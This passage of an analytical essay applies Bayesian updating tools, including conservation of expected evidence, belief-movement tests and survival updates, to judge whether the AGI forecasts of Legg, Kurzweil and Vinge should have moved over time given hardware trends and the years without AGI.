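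A forecaster who expects a development may still need to revise her forecast when it arrives. In an example that Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, people in a boat think it 80 per cent likely that there is a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8 per cent. A mile on, they will pass a spot where a sign stands if there is no waterfall. They have an 80 per cent chance of finding no sign, which would raise their estimate to 10 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of finding one, which would lower it to zero. The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 8 per cent. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends on an intermediate step that will probably come is in the same position. She should expect to become a little more confident if the step comes, and a lot less confident if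 it doesn't.

The theorem applies only if the forecaster trusts her later self, a condition that matters for people but not for ideal reasoners. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying who knows that he will think a crash far more likely once he is on board. He shouldn't raise his estimate in advance. Similarly, a person who expects to be swept up in the next wave of excitement about AI may reasonably decline to change her date, although she could excuse ignoring almost anything this way if she did it often enough.

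Hardly anybody has a complete set of expectations about their own future credences. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40, and the questioner accuses her of a change she should have thought nearly impossible. But she had just given two careless numbers. Grace suggests that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answers vary as different considerations occur to them. Something like this may explain why the late years in Legg's two 2011 forecasts did not match.

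Conservation of expected evidence concerns what a forecaster now expects to believe later, so it doesn't require anyone to agree with a forecast they made in 2009. Carlsmith advises a forecaster who now has a better number to say "oops" and give it, even if their earlier self would have called the change absurdly unlikely.

### Which numbers have to balance

Conservation of expected evidence implies that a rational credence is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, provided that the question stays the same. "AGI by the end of 2028" meets this condition because its deadline is fixed. "AGI within ten years" becomes a new question every year as its deadline moves, so there is no reason to expect the changes in its probability to average out to zero.

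The mean date is a martingale too, since it is an average of years weighted by credences, but the median date is not. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI equally likely to arrive in 2020, 2029 or 2050, so her median is 2029 and her mean is 2033. If someone then tells her the true year, her median and mean will both move to that year, which is 2033 on average. She can therefore rationally expect her median to move four years later on average, while her expected mean stays at 2033. Her credence in AGI by 2029, which is two-thirds, also stays the same on average, since it has a two-thirds chance of going to 1 and a one-third chance of going to 0.

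| Quantity | Now | If 2020 | If 2029 | If 2050 | Average after learning the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2029 | 2020 | 2029 | 2050 | 2033 |
| Mean date | 2033 | 2020 | 2029 | 2050 | 2033 |
| Probability of AGI by 2029 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

Conservation of expected evidence constrains means and probabilities of fixed events, but not medians. A forecaster with a long tail of late years may therefore find that her median drifts later on average as she learns more, and that drift does not prove bias. Nor is a median that never changes necessarily more rational. Legg's 2028 changed from a mean to a median, so the repeated year does not by itself show whether he obeyed the theorem. "Fifty per cent by 2028" is better evidence because it is a probability for one fixed deadline.

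Giving the probability of AGI by a deadline has another advantage over giving a mean date. Anyone who thinks AGI might never arrive has no finite mean date, since no finite year can represent "never". Vinge, who wrote that the singularity might not happen, could have given a probability for 2030 but not a mean date. Neither he nor Kurzweil attached a probability to his year until Kurzweil said "certainly" in 2026, so their records contain almost nothing to check against the theorem.

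### How much a credence should move

Conservation of expected evidence constrains the average direction of a change in belief. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) derived from it a result about the amount of change. On average, a rational person who keeps changing her mind should be growing more certain, and one who grows certain should have changed her mind along the way. Their prepublication manuscript (2019) gives the proofs.

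Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence over time, with the credence written as a fraction. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current credence. It is highest at 50 per cent, where it equals 0.25, and is 0 at complete certainty either way. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in uncertainty between two times, and it is negative if uncertainty has risen. For a Bayesian, expected belief movement equals expected uncertainty reduction over any period and with any kind of evidence.

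The proof is short. For a single step from credence p to credence q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The current forecast p is already known when the step to the next forecast q occurs, so 2p − 1 is a constant. The expected value of p − q is zero because the forecast is a martingale. The product (2p − 1)(p − q) therefore has an expected value of zero, and so does the sum of these products over many steps.

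If a question will eventually have a definite answer, the total movement a forecaster should expect equals her initial uncertainty. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, she predicts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, starting at 25 per cent. If the first toss is heads, her credence rises to 50 per cent and then goes to 0 or 100, for a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

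If a forecast starts at 50 per cent, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. If the evidence on an eighteen-year deadline came in evenly, that would be about 0.014 a year, or a typical change of about 12 percentage points every year. Few AGI forecasters would be comfortable announcing changes that large every year, and Legg announced no such changes.

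His November revision was 15 points. If we treat it as a step on one fixed question, the movement is 0.15², or 0.0225, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.2275. This match is not evidence of whether he reasoned well, because any step that starts at 50 per cent gives equal figures (2p − 1 is then zero). But going by the credences he has stated, 91 per cent of the uncertainty he had in 2011 remained with about two years left. Either he thinks that most of the evidence about 2028 comes very late, or he had not used much of the evidence that came early.

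One record cannot settle whether a forecaster is updating correctly, though Augenblick and Rabin show that a single stream of beliefs can look suspicious for moving too much. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in probability. For a Bayesian who starts at 50 per cent, the probability that total movement exceeds 5 is at most 5 per cent. They prove that this threshold can be lowered to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true figure is near 1.31. Passing even 1.31 would take 33 swings between 40 and 60 per cent.

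Too little movement in a single stream of forecasts cannot show that the forecaster is irrational. They describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the campaign without one. Each day without a gaffe makes his victory slightly more likely. Half the time he wins, and an observer who has made no mistake will have gone from 50 to 100 per cent credence in many tiny steps. The squares of these steps add up to almost nothing. With a hundred equal steps, the sum would be 0.0025, a hundredth of the expected total.

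Detecting too little movement takes many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their statistical test only when total movement reaches at least 3, a rule of thumb they chose after simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of belief changes. Each forecast that starts at 50 per cent and resolves contributes 0.25 on average, so reaching 3 takes about twelve. Legg has made one long-running public forecast about AGI by 2028. Adding the same forecast from eleven colleagues would not help much, because they all saw the same news and the same outcome will resolve all their forecasts.

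### What ordinary forecasters do

Augenblick and Rabin studied shorter-term forecasts from a tournament in which 3,408 volunteers gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers encouraged the volunteers to update, and they made nearly 600,000 assessments. On average, their beliefs moved 20 per cent more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. About 64 per cent of the forecasters moved too much, and those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Noise in how people reported their beliefs could explain the excess only if the errors had a standard deviation of 13 points around a true belief of 50 per cent, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

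Other sources of probabilities came closer to the ideal. An algorithm's estimates of a baseball team's chance of winning, updated after every play, moved about 7 per cent too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5 per cent too much, but the excess fell to about 1 per cent once the researchers removed very small trades.

This counts a little in favour of the people who kept their dates. If forecasters generally revise too much, one who revises less than his peers may be closer to the right amount. But the tournament questions resolved within a few years and produced a steady flow of relevant news, and an average excess of 20 per cent does not suggest that a forecast should stay fixed for fifteen years. The volunteers were also paid for taking part, not for accuracy, so they had little financial reason to avoid needless revisions.

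The test is also weakest against forecasters who ignore evidence entirely, which is where it would be most useful. Augenblick and Rabin model an underreacting forecaster as one who moves her odds by less than the Bayes factor. At half weight, evidence that should take her from 50 per cent to 70 takes her only to about 60. In their simulations, a person who gave evidence three-quarters of its proper weight showed about 27 per cent less movement than the reduction in her uncertainty called for, and enough forecasts from such people would expose the bias. But a forecaster who gives the evidence no weight says 50 per cent every year until the answer arrives, then jumps to 0 or 100. His total movement is 0.25, exactly the expected amount, whichever way it turns out.

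Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test treats a person who ignores a signal the same as a Bayesian who never received it, because the two hold the same beliefs. They think this is sometimes a merit, since a rational person can miss a piece of news, though perhaps not a glaring one. As a result, a forecaster who ignores all evidence and never revises an AGI date can pass a test that a mildly stubborn forecaster would fail.

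Calibration can also fail to expose wasted information. Augenblick and Rabin imagine the opposite of a forecaster who never revises, somebody who forgets everything except the latest signal. His beliefs never settle, so he fails the movement test badly, yet he is well calibrated because each belief is right given that one signal. He wastes information, as does the man who always says 50 per cent.

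### Movement in a date

Most people who forecast AGI give a year and no probability, so a similar test for dates would be useful. One exists for mean dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the expected movement of a mean equals the expected reduction in the variance, the usual measure of a distribution's spread. But the test requires some idea of the spread, because without it any sequence of means could be likely for some rational person.

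A forecaster with a mean date of 2038 can be 99 per cent sure that next year's news will bring it forward to 2028 without violating conservation of expected evidence, provided the remaining 1 per cent is a chance of news that would push the mean to the year 3028. The probability-weighted average is still 2038. This is possible because AGI can't arrive in the past, but there is no limit on how late it could arrive. A mean date that keeps moving earlier therefore doesn't prove that her forecasts are inconsistent unless we know how much weight she gives to the very distant future.

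Limiting the possible years limits how far a forecast's mean date can be expected to move. Somebody certain that AGI will arrive between 2010 and 2050, with a mean of 2028, can expect the mean's total squared movement to be at most 22 × 18, or 396. Legg's 2009 forecast allows a more precise figure, because he gave enough of his distribution to work out its variance. The log-normal curve that fits his figures has a variance of about 42, or a standard deviation of about six and a half years. If he had learned at an even rate over the following eighteen years, his mean date would typically have moved about a year and a half earlier or later each year. At the end of 2011 he said that it had not moved.

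Two years are too few to draw a conclusion from that, and afterwards he gave medians. The forecasters who did revise are no easier to judge by this method. Hassabis moved his date earlier twice within a year, and whether he moved it too far depends on how wide his initial distribution was.

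## How far should a date move in the years when AGI does not arrive?

A forecaster who gave AGI some chance of arriving in 2024 has to reassign that probability once 2024 ends without it. If she has learned nothing else, she should spread it over the later years in proportion to the probability each already had. This is the survival update, the change in a forecast that comes only from time passing without the event.

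Suppose her forecast is again the ten equally likely entries 2024, 2025, 2025, 2025, 2027, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2033 and 2036, with a median of 2027. Seven of the ten fall by the end of 2028, so she gives AGI a 70 per cent chance of arriving by then. At the end of 2026, with no AGI, she crosses out the first four. The other six are still equally likely, so her median is now 2029 and her probability of AGI by the end of 2028 is three in six, or 50 per cent.

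For the general case, let F(x) be the probability she originally gave to arrival by the end of year x. If nothing has come by the end of year t, her probability for a later deadline D should be

P(arrival by D, given none by t) = (F(D) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

In the example this is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. The medical modelling paper *Modelling disease impact* (2023) uses the same rule to rescale the distribution of ages at death for people who have already reached a given age.

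She can return to her original 70 per cent only if other evidence pushes her back. The Bayes factor this takes is

F(D) / (F(D) − F(t)),

which here is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The bottom line is the part of her on-time probability that she has not yet used up. If half of it has gone, she needs a factor of 2, and if nine-tenths has gone, she needs 10. The factor compares how likely the other news is if AGI arrives in the time left before the deadline with how likely it is if AGI arrives later or never.

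The calculations below assume that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, and "by 2028" means by the last day of 2028. The update for AGI not having arrived doesn't apply to anyone who thinks the language models of 2023 already qualified.

### Empty drawers

People are surprisingly bad at this kind of update. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave 61 students a problem about a lost letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that an assistant put the letter in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely, and otherwise it is somewhere else. The students had to judge how likely the letter was to be in the desk as they opened the drawers one at a time and found nothing.

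After n empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − n)/(10 − n), as Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* shows. That is 78 per cent after one drawer, 67 per cent after four and 33 per cent after seven. Meanwhile, the chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 10 per cent at the start to 33 per cent after seven.

Most students saw that the long-run chance falls, but 19 of the 61 held it constant, and nobody who had to give numbers got all three right. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues think these students took the 80 per cent for a fixed property of the desk, when it described their own knowledge. Redrawing the problem as a desk of ten drawers, two of them locked, helped a good deal, and between a third and two-thirds of later students solved it, depending on the group and the question. But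 none of them could apply the method to a matching problem about waiting for a bus that might have stopped running, which is much closer to waiting for AGI.

Someone who publishes a log-normal distribution, as Legg did, is unlikely to make a mistake on paper when updating it for the years in which AGI has not arrived. The mistake is easier to make in conversation, when an interviewer asks whether you are still at 50 per cent and it is natural to recall the number you gave last time.

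### Three forecasts from 1999

Imagine three people who all named 2029 as their median date at the end of 1999. One thought AGI had the same chance of arriving every year. Another had a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the end of 2029, with a standard deviation of three years. The last was certain that AGI would arrive in 2029 and in no other year. If they have learned nothing since except that AGI has not come, this is where they stand at the end of 2026:

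| Belief in 1999 | Probability of AGI by 2029 | Median date now | Bayes factor needed to undo the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year | 7%, down from 50% | End of 2056 | 14 |
| Normal curve, standard deviation 3 years | 41%, down from 50% | August 2030 | 1.5 |
| Certain of 2029 | 100%, unchanged | 2029 | 1 |

The constant-chance forecaster has used up 46 of her original 50 points, because 27 of her 30 years have passed. The bell-curve forecaster has used up only 16, because she thought AGI was unlikely before 2026. Her probability would still have been 47 per cent at the end of 2024, so for a quarter of a century she could have honestly repeated her forecast with hardly any evidence for it. If AGI still does not arrive, her probability now drops quickly, to 33 per cent at the end of 2027 and 21 per cent a year later.

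This stability required a very bold claim at the start. In 1999 she had to be 95 per cent sure that a technology nobody knew how to build would arrive within six years either side of the end of 2029. If she had allowed a standard deviation of ten years, her probability of AGI by the end of 2029 would now be 19 per cent, and she would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 4.2 to return to 50.

The certainty has to be about the year itself, because being nearly certain that AGI will arrive *by* 2029 does not help in the same way. A forecaster who gave 99 per cent to arrival by 2029 and spread it evenly over the thirty years would now be at 91 per cent, and one who spread 50 per cent evenly over the same years would be at 9 per cent. Although the first fall is harder to notice, both forecasters need the same Bayes factor, 10, to return to their original probability, because both had placed nine-tenths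 of their probability of arrival by 2029 on years that have now passed.

A forecaster who starts at exactly 100 per cent does not lose confidence as empty years pass. Falk and colleagues use the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each time a bust turns out to be empty, he becomes more hopeful about the next. If Kurzweil had been certain in 1999 that AGI would come by 2029, no number of empty years before the deadline could have lowered his confidence. If he spread the remaining probability evenly, he would have to give 2027 a chance of about one in three, and then 2028 a chance of one in two if AGI did not arrive in 2027. But he published no probability in 1999, so he could have been any of these forecasters.

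### Legg's two curves

In a 2011 interview, Legg gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates for AGI. A log-normal distribution counted from the end of 2011, with a median of 17 years and σ = 0.67, comes close to these dates. It reaches 10 per cent in early 2019 and 90 per cent in early 2052.

His 2009 forecast, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, gives a much narrower curve than the 2011 one. Counting from the start of 2010, σ is 0.35, about half as large. The middle 80 per cent of the curve runs from late 2020 to mid-2036, less than sixteen years, compared with about 33 years for the 2011 curve.

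| No AGI by the end of | 2011 curve: AGI by 2028 | Factor to reach 50% | Median | 2009 curve: AGI by 2028 | Factor to reach 50% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (When made) | 50% | 1 | End of 2028 | 63% | – | Start of 2027 |
| 2023 | 28% | 2.5 | 2034 | 48% | 1.1 | 2029 |
| 2025 | 19% | 4.4 | 2035 | 34% | 1.9 | 2030 |
| 2026 | 13% | 6.7 | 2036 | 25% | 3.0 | 2031 |

In September 2026, Legg still publicly gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. On the 2011 curve, that chance is 13 per cent if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026. To stay at 50 per cent, he must have found evidence by then that was nearly seven times as likely if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028 as if it arrives later. His recent move from 50 to 65 per cent appears to need a factor of about 1.9, but moving from 13 to 65 per cent takes about 12.5.

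The narrow 2009 curve requires much less evidence, partly because it started higher. It gave 63 per cent to arrival by the end of 2028, so a later "50 per cent by 2028" would be a small retreat. The evidence would have to multiply the odds by 3.0 to reach 50 per cent now, or by 5.5 to reach 65 per cent. These figures depend slightly on where the mode and mean fall within 2025 and 2028. Placing them at the end of those years instead of the beginning would raise the 3.0 to 3.3.

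I would not put much weight on the choice of a log-normal either, but his numbers require some skewed curve, and the comparison between wide and narrow distributions would hold under a different formula.

The narrower curve is probably closer to what Legg believed, but Shulman thought it overconfident. Legg therefore needed either a good reason for being so sure at the start or a lot of favourable evidence later. A factor of 6.7 over fifteen years, a little under three doublings of the odds, is not outlandish. Whether AI progress provided that much evidence depends on how much of the progress he had already expected.

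Legg would need stronger evidence to keep his date if his forecast is older. According to TIME, he says he made the prediction more than two decades ago. A log-normal with the same σ and a median of 2028, made at the end of 2001, would today give an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and new evidence would have to multiply the odds by 11 to restore 50 per cent.

### Vinge's window

Vinge gave a range without probabilities, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose "surprised" means a 5 per cent chance of arrival before 2005 and a 5 per cent chance of arrival after 2030 or never, with the other 90 per cent spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. His probability of arrival by 2030 starts at 95 per cent. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, 13.8 points remain for the next four years and 5 for later or never, so the probability falls to 13.8/18.8, or about 73 per cent.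 To be as confident as he was in 1993, he would need other evidence that multiplies the odds of arrival by 2030 by 6.9.

This is the desk problem with 26 drawers, so the probability falls slowly at first and then quickly. It would still have been 91 per cent at the end of 2015. If AGI does not arrive in the next two years, the probability will be 58 per cent, and after a third year without it, 41 per cent. The chance that AGI arrives in the coming year, given that it has not arrived before, has risen from 3.6 per cent for 2005 to 18 per cent for 2027.

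Although the window has not changed, his median has moved from the end of 2017 to September 2029.

The result is very sensitive to how much probability Vinge gave to the late years. If he had given 20 per cent to "after 2030 or never", which is not unreasonable for someone who wrote that maybe it wouldn't happen at all, his probability of arrival by 2030 would have started at 80 per cent and would now be 37 per cent. But when he called the range reasonable in 2003, none of its years had passed, so he had almost nothing to update, and his was the easiest of the three unchanged forecasts to leave alone.

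### The date that stays and the date that recedes

A forecaster who believes in a constant yearly chance of AGI should keep predicting it in thirty years, which is exactly what Platt complained of. If her median is 2029 in 1999, it should be 2039 in 2009 and 2056 in 2026, even though her opinion about AI hasn't changed.

Statisticians call such a process memoryless, because the time already spent waiting does not change how much longer the wait is likely to be. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) finds that extinction is memoryless among the Artiodactyls, the hoofed mammals that include deer and cattle, so an old lineage is as likely to die out in a given period as a young one.

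A person who keeps the same AGI date as the years pass is raising her estimate of how likely AGI is in each remaining year, whether or not she notices. If we assume, each time she repeats the date, that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every later year until it arrives, a median of 2029 implies a 2.3 per cent chance per year in 1999 and a 21 per cent chance per year at the end of 2026. Legg's "50 per cent by 2028" implied 4 per cent a year at the end of 2011 and 13 per cent at the end of 2023. His 65 per cent implies about 41 per cent a year now.

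Forecasters who don't know the yearly chance of AGI, and have to learn it from the years without AGI, should push their date back by more than a year for each year that passes. Laplace's rule of succession says that after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) applies the rule to AGI, counting each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field as a failure. With 65 failures by the end of 2021, the chance for 2022 is 1 in 67.

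Under this rule the median wait is n + 1 years. The median date is 2087 when calculated at the end of 2021 and 2097 when calculated at the end of 2026, so five years without AGI move it ten years later. The astronomy paper *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) describes a related pattern, in which a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its present age. Applied to a wait, this means that the longer you have waited, the longer you should expect to keep waiting.

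Laplace's rule gives AGI much too high a probability at the start. Epoch AI points out that people at Dartmouth using the rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance of arriving within ten. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, which Epoch AI is explaining, replaces it with a rule that has two settings, a starting chance and a number of "virtual successes". The surer the forecaster is of the starting chance, the more virtual successes they should use, and the less each failure lowers their estimate. If the starting chance is 1 in 100 a year, then after a hundred failures a forecaster with one virtual success should come down to 1 in 200, but a forecaster with ten should come down only to 1 in 110.

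Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8 per cent. He deliberately left out almost everything people know about how AI works, including how close current systems seem to AGI. A forecaster who gives 50 per cent by 2028 must be relying on evidence other than the passage of time.

### When the waiting began

One could defend a fixed date by arguing that AGI had no real chance of arriving in the early years. For example, if AGI required more powerful computers than existed in 2012, its absence that year is not evidence about when it will arrive. Davidson uses the term "regime start-time" for the point when failure starts to be informative.

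Legg's reasoning is partly like this. In the passages of his 2009 post that Al Fin quoted, he concluded that the computers he expected by 2020 would leave algorithms as the main obstacle. Suppose, then, that he gave AGI no chance of arriving before 2020 and a 50 per cent chance of arriving from 2020 through 2028, with the same chance each year if it had not already arrived. He could have stayed at 50 per cent throughout the 2010s without any favourable evidence. But he would be at 32 per cent by the end of 2023 and 14 per cent by the end of 2026, when evidence would have to multiply his odds by 6.0 to return him to 50. That is close to the 6.7 from his 2011 percentiles, so a late start does very little to justify an unchanged date in 2026.

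Some years also contain more attempts at AGI than others. Davidson ran his model with calendar years as the trials, then with each 1 per cent increase in total researcher-years, and then with each 1 per cent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4, 8 and 15 per cent respectively. If computing power is the right measure, a year of fast growth in computing power without AGI counts more heavily against the forecast than a year of slow growth, because it contains more attempts, though the years left before the deadline also contain more.

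### Broad forecasts and two-humped ones

Many forecasters now publish whole distributions, and their dates should move quite fast if AGI does not arrive. *Broad timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes several of these distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is known for short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gives a 28 per cent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and 35 per cent during the next term. If such AI has not arrived by January 2029 and he has learned nothing else, his median should move about three years, to early 2033, even if he made no mistake in his original forecast.

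Ord objects to naming a single year, partly because most listeners treat it as the point after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from three years to a hundred.

When a distribution has two humps, its median can jump. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* expects either that ordinary deep learning will produce AGI within about two decades or that a large roadblock will require a major scientific breakthrough. Suppose someone with this view gives 60 per cent to the years from 2020 to 2039, spread evenly, and 40 per cent to some time after 2070. Her median starts at 2036, and six years without AGI move it only to 2039. After a seventh, 2026, the early hump holds less than half of the remaining probability, and her median jumps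 past 2070. In that one year her probability of AGI by 2039 falls by only about two percentage points, a change she might reasonably not announce, but her median moves by more than thirty years.

All these calculations count only the absence of AGI, but a year can also pass without the intermediate progress a forecaster expected. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the near-term odds that AI would fully automate AI research because its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 "pretty plausible" and did not see it. Legg had expected a proto-AGI by the end of 2019, and that did not arrive either. The 6.7 is therefore a net figure, because the good news since 2011 had to make up for that delay as well as the absence of AGI.

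## Was the evidence since the 1990s neutral for the reasoning behind the dates?

Whether Legg got enough good news to keep his date depends on why he expected AGI by 2028, since an event that supports one argument for a date may have no bearing on another. Legg, Kurzweil and Vinge all reasoned from the growth of computer hardware, but their forecasts required different things of that growth.

### Three arguments from hardware

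Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations a second, assuming about 100 trillion connections between neurons and 200 calculations a second for each. In Scientific American he wrote that computer speed per dollar took three years to double in the first half of the century (from 1910), two years from then until 1966, and only one year by the time he was writing. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, a pattern he named the law of accelerating returns. By his reckoning, a $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020. He allowed roughly another decade for the software, which he thought people would develop largely by studying the brain. In Edge's *The Singularity* he conceded that the software was the more controversial part.

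Kurzweil adjusted the inputs several times. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, shows that he had halved his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^16 calculations a second. A 2004 blog post, A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations*, gives 2023 as the year in which $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing, while an undated timeline in the German trade magazine Computerwoche gives 2020. He had allowed enough years for software that these changes did not require him to move the 2029 date.

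Fast growth also limited how much a mistake about the brain could delay the date. In a debate in 2000, Kurzweil said that if his estimate was out by a factor of a thousand, the date would be nine years later, and if it was out by a million, seventeen years later. The delays are that short only if computing per dollar doubles every ten or eleven months.

Legg told Patel that the growth of computing power and data would make scalable algorithms, which keep improving when given more of both, so valuable that people would find them. This argument did not depend on a $1,000 computer matching the brain's computing power. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he looked to the brain for hints about what those algorithms might be. Neuroscientists had found that the brain uses temporal difference learning, or learning from the gap between successive predictions of reward, and AI researchers already had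 programs that did the same. He told a reader that as such hints accumulate, the range of designs left to search shrinks exponentially.

Vinge reported the dispute over the brain's computing power without settling it. Most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own window was almost the same, 2005 to 2030. A minority thought single neurons might compute far more than people assumed, which would leave the machines of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power. In that case, Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity*, the Singularity might never happen. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

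### When a boom is weak evidence

How much the deep-learning boom counts in favour of AGI by 2028 depends on what a forecaster thought would happen if he was wrong.

Legg could have been wrong in two ways. There might have been no boom, because chips stopped improving or nobody found algorithms that improve with scale. Or the boom might have come on schedule and then met some further obstacle, such as the difficulty of getting a machine to learn a job over several months. Suppose he gave 50 per cent to AGI by 2028 and 25 per cent to each kind of failure. The boom rules out the first kind, so his probability of AGI by 2028 rises to 50/75, or 67 per cent. If he had been surer of his premises, and had given 5 per cent to no boom and 45 per cent to a boom that falls short, it would rise only to 50/95, or 53 per cent.

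Legg was very sure of his premises. In the 2009 post he gloated about the people who had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that supercomputers could not keep getting faster at the same rate. His confidence makes his calm during the boom reasonable, but it also means he could not use the boom as strong evidence to offset the years without AGI, because he already thought it almost certain to happen. Someone who had doubted the premises in 2009 would have learned more when they came true.

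### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, described the growth of computing per dollar as "perfectly smooth" over 110 years, and extended his graph to 2008. The trend had already begun to weaken. Until the mid-2000s, manufacturers could shrink transistors and run them faster without making the chip hotter. After that, they no longer could, and clock speeds levelled off. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the records of several futurists in 2022, recalls that engineers expected this so widely that undergraduate classes discussed it. He also objects to Kurzweil's evidence that growth was accelerating. He says Kurzweil drew a curve through a run of points for silicon chips and one very old point from before silicon, and that the old point made the curve bend upward.

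Epoch AI later studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. The doubling time had lengthened, but the law of accelerating returns required it to shorten. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (July 2009), Kurzweil said that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since he was a student and would do so again within 25 years. At that rate it would have grown nearly two-millionfold by the end of 2026, compared with about 125-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

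Kurzweil's 1999 book predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would match the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, compares this with an Apple desktop that cost more than $10,000 and managed 11 trillion a second, and puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold. That comparison overstates the shortfall, because graphics cards had long been a cheaper source of computing power. Legg had noted ten years earlier that a PC with two good ones reached about 10 trillion. The best consumer cards of 2019 cost roughly $1,000 and did about 13 trillion each, so $6,000 bought about 80 trillion, and Kurzweil's prediction was too high by a factor of about 250.

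A 250-fold gap takes eight years to close at one doubling a year, and twenty at one doubling every two and a half years. At the slower rate, the machine that Kurzweil expected in 2019 would arrive in about 2039, ten years after his date for the AGI it was supposed to make possible.

A lower estimate of the brain's computing power could support Kurzweil's 2029 date. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. At that figure, the $6,000 machine would arrive in about 2028. But Carlsmith thought anything from 10^13 to 10^17 quite plausible, which puts the machine anywhere between 2011 and 2045. Because that range is so wide, the slowdown in chips is weaker evidence against Kurzweil's date than the 250-fold miss suggests.

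### Money in place of cheap chips

AI companies overcame the slowdown by buying far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 operations, and that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Cheaper chips account for only about 20-fold of that 40-millionfold increase. Most of the rest came from larger budgets, longer training runs and chips designed for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use.

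Legg's forecasts for supercomputers show the same substitution. He expected 10^18 calculations a second by 2020, which required the record on LINPACK, the test he plotted, to rise about 570-fold from the end of 2009. It rose about 250-fold and did not pass 10^18 until 2022. He also expected 10^20 before 2030. El Capitan, which took the record in November 2024, reached 1.7 × 10^18, so he will almost certainly miss that target on LINPACK. But in 2024, more than five years before the deadline, Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, or about 10^20 in total.

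This supports Legg's argument nearly as well as the trend holding would have, because he needed people looking for algorithms to have a great deal of computing power, and they did. But it replaces one of Kurzweil's premises with another. He argued from what $1,000 would buy and claimed that booms and recessions did not affect the trend, whereas they plainly do affect investment in AI.

The change also affects how a forecast spreads its probability across years. Chips can keep improving at a modest rate for a long time, but budgets cannot grow severalfold every year for long, because the size of the economy limits them. If AGI depends mainly on scale, it is most likely to arrive while budgets are still growing rapidly, and the chance per year falls afterwards. This favours a date of 2028 over one in the 2040s, for a reason that none of the three men gave in the 1990s or 2000s.

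### The signs Vinge listed

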